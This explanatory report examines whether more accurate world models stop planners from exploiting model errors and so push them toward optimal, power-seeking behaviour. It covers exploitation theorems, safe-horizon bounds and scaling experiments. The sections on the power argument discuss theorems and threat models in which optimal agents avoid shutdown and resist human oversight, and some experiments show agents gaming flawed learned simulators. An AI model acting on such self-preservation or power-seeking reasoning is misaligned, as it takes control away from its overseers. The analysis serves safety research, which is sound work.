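# Whether better world models stop planners from exploiting model errors and lead them to seek power

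## What is the argument that better world models would make planners seek power?

A world model is a learned model that predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. Some AI agents, including ones built for robot arms, navigation and games, use a world model to plan. Before acting, they search through possible sequences of actions, predict where each would lead, and choose the one with the best predicted result. Searching through many plans tends to turn up ones that the model wrongly rates highly, and the agent then carries out a plan that works only in the model. Researchers call this model exploitation.

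One argument in AI safety is that planners look harmless today mainly because they exploit errors in their world models and so are not yet good at planning. If world models improve, this weakness should fade, and planners should come closer to the best possible behaviour for whatever objective they have. Theorems suggest that the best behaviour for most objectives involves keeping options open and avoiding shutdown.

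### States, policies and planners

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In the video game Pac-Man, a state is the arrangement of the maze, player, ghosts and remaining pellets at one moment. The actions are the directions of movement, and the transition function describes how everything on the screen responds. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

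A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state. Its value is the total reward it can expect to collect, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ to the power t:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

An optimal policy has the highest value any policy can reach in the true environment. The discount factor γ determines how far ahead rewards matter, roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, so γ = 0.9 gives an effective horizon of about 10 steps and γ = 0.99 about 100. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. The theoretical paper *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that policies then rank the same under every possible transition function, so errors in a world model can do harm only when γ is above 0.

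Agents rarely know the true transition function, so developers train a world model to approximate it. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical design. An encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state. Developers then train the world model on recorded examples (image, action, next image) until the next latent state it predicts is close to the actual one.

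The goal plays no part in this training. It arrives only at planning time, as the latent state of a goal image, and the planner looks for the sequence of H actions that makes

‖ẑ_{H+1} − z_goal‖²

as small as possible, where ẑ_{H+1} is the state that the model predicts after all H actions. Because errors build up over a long sequence, many systems carry out only the first few actions, look again, and plan afresh.

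The agent has a world model, a planner and an objective, and a developer can change any one of them without changing the others. The argument about power depends on this separation, because a better world model makes the agent better at pursuing its objective without changing the objective itself.

### How a planner exploits its model

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation in terms of value inversions, in which a world model gives policy A a higher value than policy B even though B is better in the true environment. An inversion does damage when the planner acts on it, and searching makes that more likely. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) explain in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* that a plan can have a low predicted cost either because it would work or because the model is too optimistic about it. A planner that keeps the candidates with the lowest predicted cost keeps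 both kinds, and the longer it searches, the more plans of the second kind it can collect.

In an early and often retold case, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent inside a learned copy of the video game Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, and the agent has to dodge them. The reward is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and the task counts as solved at an average above 750.

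Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the agent would die in it. This second network could then run as a game by itself, without Doom. An evolutionary algorithm tuned a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, to survive as long as possible in this simulated game. The controller is a policy rather than a planner, since it reacts to each moment without searching through future actions. But the algorithm chose among policies by their score in the model, which favours exploiting the model's mistakes just as planning does.

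In early runs the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing during some games. When a fireball began to form, the agent's movements made it vanish. Moving this way has no such effect in Doom itself. The copy was only approximate and could not keep track of the number of monsters. A policy selected for its score also tends to visit situations missing from the training data, where predictions are worst. The controller also took the second network's internal memory as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

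Their remedy was noise. A temperature setting, τ, controls how randomly the copy draws the next frame from its predictions. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and then tested each over 100 games of real Doom:

| Temperature τ | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
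| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | none | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier entry on the public leaderboard | none | 820 ± 58 |

At the lowest temperature (τ = 0.10), the agent played almost perfectly in the learned copy of Doom but worse than random in the real game. The gap is partly due to the monsters in the copy, which fail to shoot at that temperature whatever the agent does, so even a policy that hadn't learned to exploit the copy would look excellent there. At τ = 1.15, the agent did better in the real game than in the copy, and beat the best score on the leaderboard.

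Raising the temperature made the copy harder and more random, but no more faithful to Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber describe the setting as a tradeoff between realism and exploitability. For more complicated tasks, they proposed having the agent play the real game, adding its experience to the training data, and training the model and controller again. The argument about power relies on something like this repeated training.

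*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, classes the Doom case with agents that exploit a flawed environment rather than a flawed reward. That seems right, because Ha and Schmidhuber did want the agent to survive, and a perfect model of Doom would have removed the exploit without any change to the objective.

### The argument and where it comes from

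With these terms the argument runs as follows:

1. Planners now fail largely because they exploit errors in their world models.
2. Those errors shrink as developers train larger models on more data.
3. As the errors shrink, planners approach optimal policies for their objectives.
4. Optimal policies tend to seek power, meaning that they lead to states from which the agent could achieve more goals, such as staying switched on.
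5. Therefore the present incompetence of planners gives little lasting safety.

Recent experiments support the opening premise. Tian and colleagues ran standard planners on released world models and carried out the current best plan after every round of search. On one task, Wall, the agent must pass through a door between two rooms. One planner samples 300 action sequences per round and centres the next round on the 30 best. Its success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60, while the model's predicted cost kept falling. In seven of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner they tried, the planner ended up failing 14% to 68% of the problems it had solved at some point. In the other six, it ended up failing at most 8% of them.

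Agrawal and colleagues had found the fault mainly in planners that follow the model's gradients and thought this sampling method was more robust, so the newer result extends the problem to another kind of planner. It doesn't establish that model error is always the main reason planners fail, though, and exploitation was minor in six of the thirteen combinations. A further question, which covers a wider range of systems, is whether planners exploit larger and better-trained world models less in practice.

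Answering that question would also test the claim that errors shrink with data and scale. But errors may shrink without shrinking enough, so we also need to ask how accurate a model must be before exploitation stops mattering.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that better performance or more complex goals require greater accuracy. This gives developers a reason to want accurate models. But the result shows that competence requires accuracy, while the argument about power needs the converse, that an accurate model makes a planner competent.

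Planners can also become more competent without better world models. Tian and colleagues added a small network that infers the agent's actions from the states the world model predicts, and penalises plans whose actions don't match. Success on the Wall task rose from 0.39 to 0.76 with the world model unchanged. If repairs like this work widely, planners could become more competent sooner than the accuracy of their models would suggest.

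*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), is the clearest source for the step from accurate models to optimal policies, and it also supplies the main theorems about power. Those theorems cover only optimal policies in finite Markov decision processes. Turner, Smith and colleagues expect their key conclusions to generalise, and note that reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, "aims to improve learned policies toward optimality". They also warn that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, that most real tasks hide part of the state from the agent, and that the results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They therefore offer the step as an expectation about where the field is heading rather than as a theorem.

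An appendix to the paper comes closer to linking better models with more power. In it, Turner and colleagues describe an agent that learns its environment by trial and error. From the start, the agent can go left to a junction with two endings or right to a junction with three. Two of the endings on the right each require one exact action out of an astronomically large number, so the agent will almost certainly not find them by chance. The paper's measure, POWER, is roughly how well the agent can do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions.

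Suppose the reward at each ending is an independent random draw between 0 and 1. An agent that knows nothing and acts at random gets 1/2 on average. Once it knows how to reach the three easy endings, it can pick the best of three, which averages 3/4. With full knowledge it can pick the best of five, which averages 5/6. Left offers the agent more power while the two rare endings are unknown, but right offers more once it knows them. So knowing how the world works gives an agent power and also changes which actions count as seeking more. But the example concerns what an agent could achieve, and it assumes the agent with full knowledge is optimal. It doesn't show whether a planner with an accurate model would act like an optimal one.

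The premise that optimal policies tend to seek power predates the theorems. It comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some things, such as resources and survival, help with almost any final goal, so a wide range of agents will probably pursue them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a critique of the thesis, separates two claims within it. "Goal Realization" is the claim that power would help an agent realise its goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that the agent will actually seek power, which may be harder to establish. The argument from better world models can be read as an attempt to derive Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization. If power would help, an accurate model will predict that it helps, and a planner that chooses the best predicted plan will choose the one that gains power.

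For that to work, the planner's model has to represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real world. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) calls this "strategic awareness." A planner with strategic awareness could answer, about as well as humans can, questions like what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off, and it would use the answers in its plans. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, does not qualify because its models cover only the Go board, and making them more accurate about Go would not change that.

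Several questions bear on whether real planners would seek power, as optimal policies tend to. What do the power-seeking theorems prove, and do they require optimal planning? Does what holds for most reward functions also hold for the objectives designers choose? Would a better world model also be accurate about shutdown, oversight and resources?

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) come close to stating the conclusion that incompetence is a poor safeguard. They argue that optimal policies already have self-preservation tendencies. They considered it safe, at the time of writing, to train an agent to complete a task because the agent would be unable to complete it by staying active against its designers' wishes: "present-day RL agents cannot learn such complex action sequences".

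Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure retargetable when changing its objective can move its choices from one set of outcomes to another. They illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that rarely gives rewards. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never leaves the first room, so rewards elsewhere in the level can't affect what it learns, and it stays there under every reward function of the kind they consider. Go-Explore, a later algorithm built to explore thoroughly, can reach far more of the level, and changing the reward can send it to different places. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms, including planners, will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently capable ones will tend to seek power in the real world.

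This example doesn't quite fit the numbered argument. DQN fails in Montezuma's Revenge because it doesn't explore well enough to find what is outside the room, whereas the planners that Tian and colleagues tested fail because they act on false predictions. Both are forms of incompetence, but progress on one need not bring progress on the other. An agent might have an excellent model of everything it has seen and still never find the long sequence of actions that would keep it running. How much protection current incompetence gives, and how long it could last, depends on which failure prevents agents from seeking power and how quickly developers fix it.

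## How accurate must a model be before exploitation stops mattering?

Every learned world model has some error, so the argument about power holds only if exploitation becomes harmless while some error remains. How small the error must be depends mainly on how far ahead the planner looks and how hard it searches.

### How small errors add up

For a given state and action, the total variation distance is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn the model's probabilities for the next state into the true ones. If a model gives a robot arm a 90% chance of gripping a cup and the true chance is 87%, the distance is 0.03. The model error δ is the largest such distance over all states and actions, so one badly predicted action is enough to make δ large.

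The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, turns this one-step error into an error about whole policies. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the model has them right, and write h for the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). Then any policy's value in the model differs from its true value by at most

δ × h(h − 1)

The horizon appears twice because the model can err at any of roughly h steps, and each error can spoil the rewards of the roughly h steps that follow.

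At long horizons this limit can exceed h, which is the most that any policy could earn. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced the problem to the usual proof, which lets the model misplace a further δ of probability at every step. After enough steps it has misplaced more probability than there is. They tracked the probability on which model and reality still agree. Each step preserves at least a share 1 − δ of it, so at least (1 − δ)ᵗ remains after t steps. If the rest always earns the full reward in one world and nothing in the other, the values differ by

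B = Σ γᵗ [1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ] = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

With an effective horizon of 100 steps, the two limits compare as follows:

| Model error δ | Original limit | Tight limit B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 495 | 83.2 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

No bound based only on δ and h can be tighter than B, because Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches it. An agent stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The model wrongly predicts that, at each step, the agent has probability δ of moving to a state that gives no reward forever. The true value is h, and the model's value is lower by exactly B.

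### Why some inversions always remain

B limits the model's error about a single policy, but exploitation depends on how the model compares two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that value inversions, pairs of policies that the model ranks in the wrong order, are almost unavoidable. An inversion exists in any set that contains some policy along with all sufficiently similar policies, unless all policies are equally good in the model or in the true environment, or the two rank every policy identically.

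The proof is geometric and represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of its actions. Each point has a true value and a value under the model. If these two values increase fastest in different directions at some point, then moving in some direction from there raises one and lowers the other. A small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies, one with the higher true value and the other with the higher value under the model.

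To avoid every inversion, the model's value function and the true one would have to increase in the same direction at every policy. The harder half of the proof shows that they would then rank all policies identically. A policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so a value function's behaviour on any small region of policies determines its behaviour everywhere. A model that ranks policies perfectly within any such region must therefore rank all policies perfectly.

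Inversions can affect good policies as well as bad ones that no sensible planner would choose. The set of policies within any positive margin of the best, however small, contains an open region, so the theorem applies to it. The theorem also applies to policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state.

The theorem proves that inversions exist, but it doesn't establish how large they are. If two policies both come within 0.01 of the best possible value, their values differ by at most 0.01, so a planner that ranks them in the wrong order loses at most 0.01 in value.

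It also doesn't cover a planner that compares a finite list of candidate policies. For some lists, no model can produce an inversion. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a two-state task with three policies, which earn the reward in both states, in one state and in neither. They rank in the same order under every possible transition function. Which finite lists are safe in general is an open question.

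### What an inversion can cost

Let π* be the truly optimal policy and π̂ the policy that the model rates highest. The model can underrate π* and overrate π̂ by at most B each. Since it rates π̂ at least as highly as π*, a planner that follows π̂ loses at most 2B compared with the optimum, as Lobel and Parr point out. By the same reasoning, if the model ranks any two policies in the wrong order, their true values differ by at most 2B.

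B approaches zero as δ does, so although inverted pairs exist at every δ above zero, the maximum loss they can cause shrinks towards zero. The theorem that exploitability is inevitable is therefore compatible with the claim that planners approach optimal performance as their models improve. With a horizon of 100, a planner whose model has δ = 0.0001 loses at most about 2 of a possible 100. At δ = 0.01 the bound is 99.5, so it guarantees almost nothing.

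The result assumes that the planner finds the policy with the highest value in the model. If the planner settles for a policy with a lower value in the model, the possible loss grows by the difference. The result also covers convergence only in value, and two policies with nearly equal values can behave quite differently. For instance, one may keep an agent switched on while the other does not.

δ also works poorly for the many visual world models that predict one exact latent state rather than a set of probabilities. If such a prediction is even slightly wrong, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, and the limits above become useless even though the model may be excellent. Bounds for these models need to be based on the distance between the predicted and actual states.

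Even where δ makes sense, it can be a poor guide to how exploitable a model is. An appendix to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares models of a three-state environment at a horizon of 10, using policies that mix two actions in the same proportions in every state. The worst inversion had a size of 0.66 for a model with δ = 0.81 and 4.35 for one with δ = 0.64, so the less accurate model was much less exploitable. Both models were also safer than their tight limits, 8.79 and 8.52 respectively, suggested.

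### The safe horizon

To separate serious inversions from trivial ones, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* introduces a tolerance, ε. A model is ε-exploitable if reality favours one policy over another by more than ε while the model favours the other by more than ε. This can't happen when B is at most ε. Setting B equal to ε and solving for the horizon gives the longest one at which the guarantee holds, the safe horizon:

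H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

For a tolerance of 1, the maximum reward in a single step, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ, where δ is the model error. An error of 0.01 allows a horizon of 11 steps and an error of 0.0001 allows 101, so cutting the error a hundredfold lengthens the horizon only about tenfold.

That exchange rate depends on keeping the tolerance fixed while the total reward at stake grows. A tolerance of 1 is about 9% of the maximum at a horizon of 11 but only 1% at a horizon of 101. If the tolerance is instead a fixed share f of the maximum, the same equation gives a safe horizon of 1 + f/((1 − f)δ), which grows in direct proportion to accuracy:

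| Model error δ | Safe horizon, tolerance of 1 | Safe horizon, tolerance of 10% of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |
| 0.000001 | 1,001 | 111,112 |

A fixed tolerance suits a designer who worries about losses of a given size, however long the task. But the argument about power depends on whether planners come close to optimal, and a share of the maximum seems a more natural measure of that. By that measure, the horizon grows much faster than the square-root rate as models improve.

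The formula is exact for the worst case. In one example, an agent earns 1 per step until it leaves its starting state. One action always keeps it there, and the other has a chance δ of removing it for good, but the model swaps the two. Beyond the safe horizon, this model is ε-exploitable. A planner that uses it picks the risky action every time and loses exactly B.

### Shorter horizons when data is scarce

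Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015) that a planner with a rough model can do better by looking less far ahead than the task lasts, even when the designer judges it over the full task.

They suppose that the agent has tried every action n times in every state and estimates the transition probabilities from what happened. If the true horizon is h_true and the planner uses a shorter horizon h, then with high probability its loss is at most

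(h_true − h) + 2h² √( L / 2n )

where L is a logarithm that depends on the numbers of states, actions and policies in play. The first part is the price of ignoring distant rewards. The second is the price of trusting the model, and it grows with the square of the planning horizon. More data shrinks only the second part, so the best horizon lengthens as data accumulates.

Jiang and colleagues explain the effect as overfitting, in which a learner with too many options picks one that fits quirks of its data. When only immediate rewards count, just one policy can be best (leaving ties aside), regardless of the transitions. As the horizon lengthens, more policies can be best under some transition function. With 10 states and 2 actions, the number grows from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A short horizon therefore leaves the planner fewer policies that could exploit errors in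 its model.

They tested this on 1,000 random environments of that size, with a true horizon of 100 steps and between 5 and 50 short runs of data. In almost all of them, the best planning horizon grew with the amount of data, but on average it stayed far below 100. They found a similar pattern in a planner that had an accurate simulator but was limited in how many simulated runs it could use. Its best search depth increased as the number of runs rose from 5,000 to 100,000. Too little search can therefore favor a shorter planning horizon, as an inaccurate model does.

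The formula also suggests how much more data long horizons require. If h becomes ten times longer, n must grow about 10,000-fold to keep the second part from increasing, ignoring changes in L. The safe horizon for a fixed tolerance gives the same figure, since a tenfold longer horizon needs a hundredfold smaller error and statistical error falls only with the square root of the data. This applies to an agent that learns about each state and action separately. Agents that generalise can need less data. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) proves that an agent facing a series of similar tasks can pool data across them to improve its models and plan further ahead in each new task.

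Current planners can have very short horizons. *HaM-World* (2026) took trained world models for four simulated control tasks and changed only how far ahead the planner looked. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, scores on three of the four tasks were between 8.8% and 85.8% lower than at the usual setting of 6. These planners replan after every step, so they can keep acting indefinitely, but each plan covers only the near future. This matters for power-seeking because the benefits of keeping options open often come late.

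### What happens when the planner searches harder

The limit of 2B holds for any planner that finds the model's best policy. Most planners examine only a limited number of plans, and a longer search can find more overrated ones. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general problem that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if the individual estimates are unbiased. In their example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly 0, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option disappoints by 0.85 on average. The disappointment shrinks when the true values are further apart, which remained true after Smith and Winkler corrected their figures in 2007.

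Now let a planner compare N plans whose errors are independent and normal with spread σ. The chance that any one error exceeds x falls roughly like e^(−x²/2σ²). The largest of N errors lies near the point where N times this chance is about 1, which gives

largest error ≈ σ √(2 ln N)

The expected largest error never exceeds this figure. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) uses the same inequality for a different selection problem and notes that the inequality holds for any error distribution whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

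A standard planner might score 9,000 plans before acting, which puts the limit at about 4.3σ. Squaring the number of plans, to 81 million, raises the limit only to 6.0σ. Halving σ halves the limit, and the planner would have to score about 6.6 quadrillion plans, the fourth power of 9,000, to undo that improvement. If errors behave this way, modest gains in accuracy outweigh enormous increases in search.

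A planner can also overrate a plan without losing anything by choosing it. If all the plans are equally good, the chosen plan does worse than predicted but no worse than the alternatives would have. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a fixed set of N candidates and errors of scale σ that are unrelated to the candidates' quality, the chosen plan falls short of the best one by at most 2σ√(2 ln N) on average.

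Only some model errors affect which plan a planner chooses. If a model overrates every plan by the same amount, the planner picks the same plan it would have picked without the error. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, use the term "decision-relevant residual" for the part of the error that can change how plans rank. If the best plan beats the runner-up by more than twice this residual, the planner is certain to choose it. In the models they tested, between 35% and 83% of the variance in the error was the same for every plan considered from a given state. A planner can therefore choose well with a quite inaccurate model, and further training can lower the model's prediction error without improving the planner's choices. But search fills the shortlist with nearly tied plans, which small errors can reorder.

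Lu and colleagues also directly compared increasing search with reducing model error on PushT, a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block to a target position. A planner with one trained model succeeded in 89.6% of trials, and in 89.3% when it considered three times as many plans. Combining the scores of three separately trained copies of the model, with a penalty where the copies disagreed, raised success to 92.0%. The gain is small but in the direction the formula predicts.

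Jia and colleagues asked whether planners fail because they miss good plans or because they overrate bad ones. They had the model score known solutions to the tasks. In 29 of 34 failures on PushT, the model scored the known solution above every plan the planner had tried, so the planner had not found it. In all 67 failures on Metaworld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, the model scored at least one plan the planner had tried at least as highly as the known solution. The objective wasn't the cause, since it separated success from failure well when Jia and colleagues applied it to real outcomes. On predicted outcomes, it did little better than chance.

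A search four times larger raised successes on PushT from 62 to 70 of 96, but on Metaworld they fell from 45 to 43 of 112. With a second world model, successes rose on both, from 68 to 70 on PushT and from 27 to 34 on Metaworld, though the Metaworld gain could be chance.

They then made the first PushT model worse by storing its numbers less precisely, without changing the tasks or the planner. Overrated plans accounted for 22% of failures at full precision, 80% at 6 bits and 91% at 4 bits. This is good evidence that model error can determine whether exploitation is the main problem. It also means that once a model is accurate enough, the remaining failures come largely from weak search, and a developer can reduce them by using more computing power.

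### When errors are easier to find

Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the worst results from longer search. With such errors, considering more plans makes the chosen plan look better than it is, but doesn't make it worse on average. Yet on the Wall task that Tian and colleagues used, success fell by half as the search went on.

More search can cancel gains in accuracy if the model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x falls like 1/x². The largest of N errors then grows like √N, so searching four times as many plans cancels the benefit of halving the errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is about errors in reward, but its results apply to any score that is the sum of a true value and an independent error. If the error has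 a heavy tail and the true value has a sufficiently lighter one, options with extremely high scores are on average no better than a random option. If the error has a very light tail and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit as the score does. Both results require this independence, which Kwa and colleagues think is often absent in practice.

Another possible cause is that a few overrated plans pull the whole search towards a region where the model is inaccurate, because each round of plans centres on the best of the last. Tian and colleagues limited each action to the range seen in training, which cut the share of solved problems that the planner went on to lose from 52% to 37% on Wall. On Cube, a task with a robot arm, the share stayed at 16%, because the failing plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. The model's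 predictions were almost no use for detecting these failures, since the failing plans seemed to end in realistic states.

Gradient search can exploit model errors more than random search can, because it computes which small changes to a plan would raise its score and makes them all at once. Suppose a plan consists of 50 numbers, and nudging each one shifts the model's error up or down by 0.01. Random nudges mostly cancel and typically shift the total error by about 0.07. In a region where the true value is flat, a planner that follows the gradient can choose all 50 nudges to raise the error, for a total shift of 0.5. Random nudges would match that about once in 10¹⁵ tries. The number of plans examined is therefore not a useful measure of how hard a gradient planner searches.

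The limit of 2B still holds for any of these methods, but it depends on δ, the worst error anywhere, whereas σ describes typical errors among the plans considered. A model can have a tiny σ on ordinary plans and a large δ because of a few situations it has never seen. A weak search will rarely reach those situations but a strong one may lead directly to them, so the harder a planner searches, the closer its model has to come to being accurate everywhere.

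Developers can also make the errors harder to reach. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) blocks the gradient through the model's state inputs, where small changes can produce large false improvements, and keeps only the gradient through the actions. Agrawal and colleagues instead find out where the action sequences that a gradient planner proposes really lead, then train the model further on those outcomes. This reduces the model's errors where the planner tends to search.

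## Do larger and better-trained world models get exploited less in practice?

Developers can improve a world model by making it larger, training it on more data, or collecting data where their planner has gone wrong. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 cover all three, but few measure exploitation itself, which requires comparing what the model predicted for the chosen plan with what happened when the agent carried it out. Most report either prediction error, usually on recordings the planner didn't help produce, or task success, which also depends on the search, the objective and how often the agent replans.

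### Model size

Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, trained separate world models for 26 Atari games and varied only the number of layers, from 2 to 96, or about 6 million to 300 million parameters. All the models for a given game learned from the same 100,000 recorded steps, about two hours of play. A skilled policy produced the recordings, with random actions mixed in. The share of random actions fell from 100% at the start to 20% by step 10,000, and over the whole recording more than 90% of the actions were the skilled policy's.

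More layers improved predictions of unseen play in fewer than half of the games:

| Effect of more layers on prediction error | Number of games | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Error falls | 12 | Assault, DemonAttack |
| Error rises beyond a modest size | 6 | Amidar, Breakout |
| Error rises, then falls again | 2 | Pong, Qbert |
| Little change beyond a small size | 6 | Freeway, KungFuMaster |

In Amidar, the best models had 8 to 12 layers. Deeper ones fitted their training data almost perfectly but predicted new play worse, which is ordinary overfitting. In Pong, the error fell as depth increased to 8 layers, rose between 12 and 48, and was lowest at 96.

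Kim then trained policies entirely inside the best model for each game and tested them in the real games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the skilled policy scores 1, the median result was 0.77. In Amidar, Gopher and Seaquest, the new policies beat the one that had produced the data.

Kim also compared policies from world models of different sizes in four games. In Amidar and Qbert, policies trained in 12-layer models did significantly better than those trained in larger ones, with 48 and 24 layers. In DemonAttack, a 48-layer model gave better policies than a 24-layer one. In KungFuMaster, models with 4 and 8 layers did about equally well. Prediction error was a good guide to which model would produce the better policy.

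This counts against the simple claim that larger models are exploited less, since policies trained in a larger model can do worse when the amount of data is fixed. But exploitation may not explain why they do worse. Kim compares the policies' real scores with each other, not with the scores the same policies earned inside the models. The rewards also came from a separate network, and policies tended to do better in games where that network was more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.41), so reward errors may cause some of the shortfall.

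When Kim instead trained one model on all 26 games together, increasing its size to about 1.2 billion parameters didn't worsen its predictions in any game, once it was large enough to fit its training data. In the four games Kim compared, this joint model was less accurate than a model of the same size trained on that game alone. Joint training also provides 26 times as much data in total, though no more about any one game, so the result doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of data. The joint result is still more relevant to the argument about power, which assumes that developers will increase both.

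In a more ambitious case, Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap (2025) trained a world model on recorded Minecraft play and then trained the policy of their agent, Dreamer 4, inside that model. In the real game, the policy sometimes obtained diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. A policy that relied mainly on the model's mistakes could hardly have done that. This success shows that the model was accurate enough for the task, but not that a smaller model would have been exploited more.

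### More data

Tests that add data while holding everything else fixed are hard to find. The closest is in *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robot arms. The planner takes over from a robot's usual policy when the robot seems to have stopped making progress. It uses a world model to search for a short correction, then returns control to the policy.

On a simulated task of opening a cabinet's middle drawer, the policy alone succeeded in 66.7% of trials. With a planner whose world model had learned only from 200 recordings of that policy, it succeeded in 81.3%. When Crosby and colleagues added 53 minutes of demonstrations by human operators to the world model's training data, about 90% of them showing other tasks, success rose to 93.7%.

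The extra demonstrations improved the model, but they also widened the planner's search, because this planner only tries action sequences that resemble those in its data. Crosby and colleagues attribute the difference to better coverage of states and actions, which could have helped through the model or the search. The comparison also covers only one task and records success rather than exploitation.

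Even with all the data, the planner sometimes exploited its model. In 3,000 trials across ten tasks, it turned 369 of the policy's failures into successes and 102 of its successes into failures. Some of those 102 failures began with false alarms, when the planner took over from a policy that was about to succeed. But the world model made errors on the one task where the planner did more harm than good, putting a wine bottle on top of a cabinet. It predicted successful grasps of the thin bottle that did not happen in the simulator, and the robot sometimes tipped the bottle over. On another task with the same bottle, putting it on a rack, the planner raised the success rate by 20.7 percentage points.

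### Data from the planner's own failures

Even a large dataset can miss the situations that a planner seeks out because its model overrates them. Developers can cover these situations by deploying the planner, recording the actual results of its plans, training the model further on those recordings, and repeating the process. The idea goes back to Dyna, an agent design that Richard Sutton described in 1991.

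*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) used this loop to repair a planner that is itself a trained neural network. The planner starts with a plan to do nothing and improves it eight times, using the world model's prediction for the current plan and the gradient of the plan's score. It needs 9 simulated runs per decision, compared with 9,000 for a standard sampling planner. Because the network is trained entirely inside the world model, it can learn to exploit the model's errors, much as the controller did in the Doom experiment.

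In one of Sommer and Schilling's tasks, a simulated robot arm has to pick up a cube and move it to a goal position. When they looked at the planner's failures with a world model called LeWorldModel, they found imagined grasps, in which the gripper missed the cube but the model predicted that the cube would stick to the arm anyway. More search can't fix this kind of error, because the model predicts that the failing plan will succeed.

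In each round of repair, they recorded 3,600 episodes with the trained planners, mixed them in equal parts with the original data, trained the world model further and then retrained the planner. They did this for LeWorldModel and for a second world model, PLDM. An arm that does nothing succeeds in 56% of trials on this task, so they also report the share of the remaining 44 points that the planner gains:

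| World model | Success before | Success after | Share of possible gain before | Share of possible gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4% | 88.6% |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6% | 84.8% |

With PLDM, the failure rate fell from 14.7% to 6.7%. These figures come from whichever of two rounds did better on separate validation tasks. PLDM did better in the second round, which raised its validation success from 83.25% to 90.33%. LeWorldModel did not improve further in the second round.

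Sommer and Schilling say that imagined grasps became much rarer in LeWorldModel, though they give no count. PLDM improved more, but they don't describe what its failures looked like. They also didn't test whether 3,600 episodes from another source would have helped as much, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of corrective data from the benefit of more data. They conclude that the repair reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it, and they leave open the question of when it recurs.

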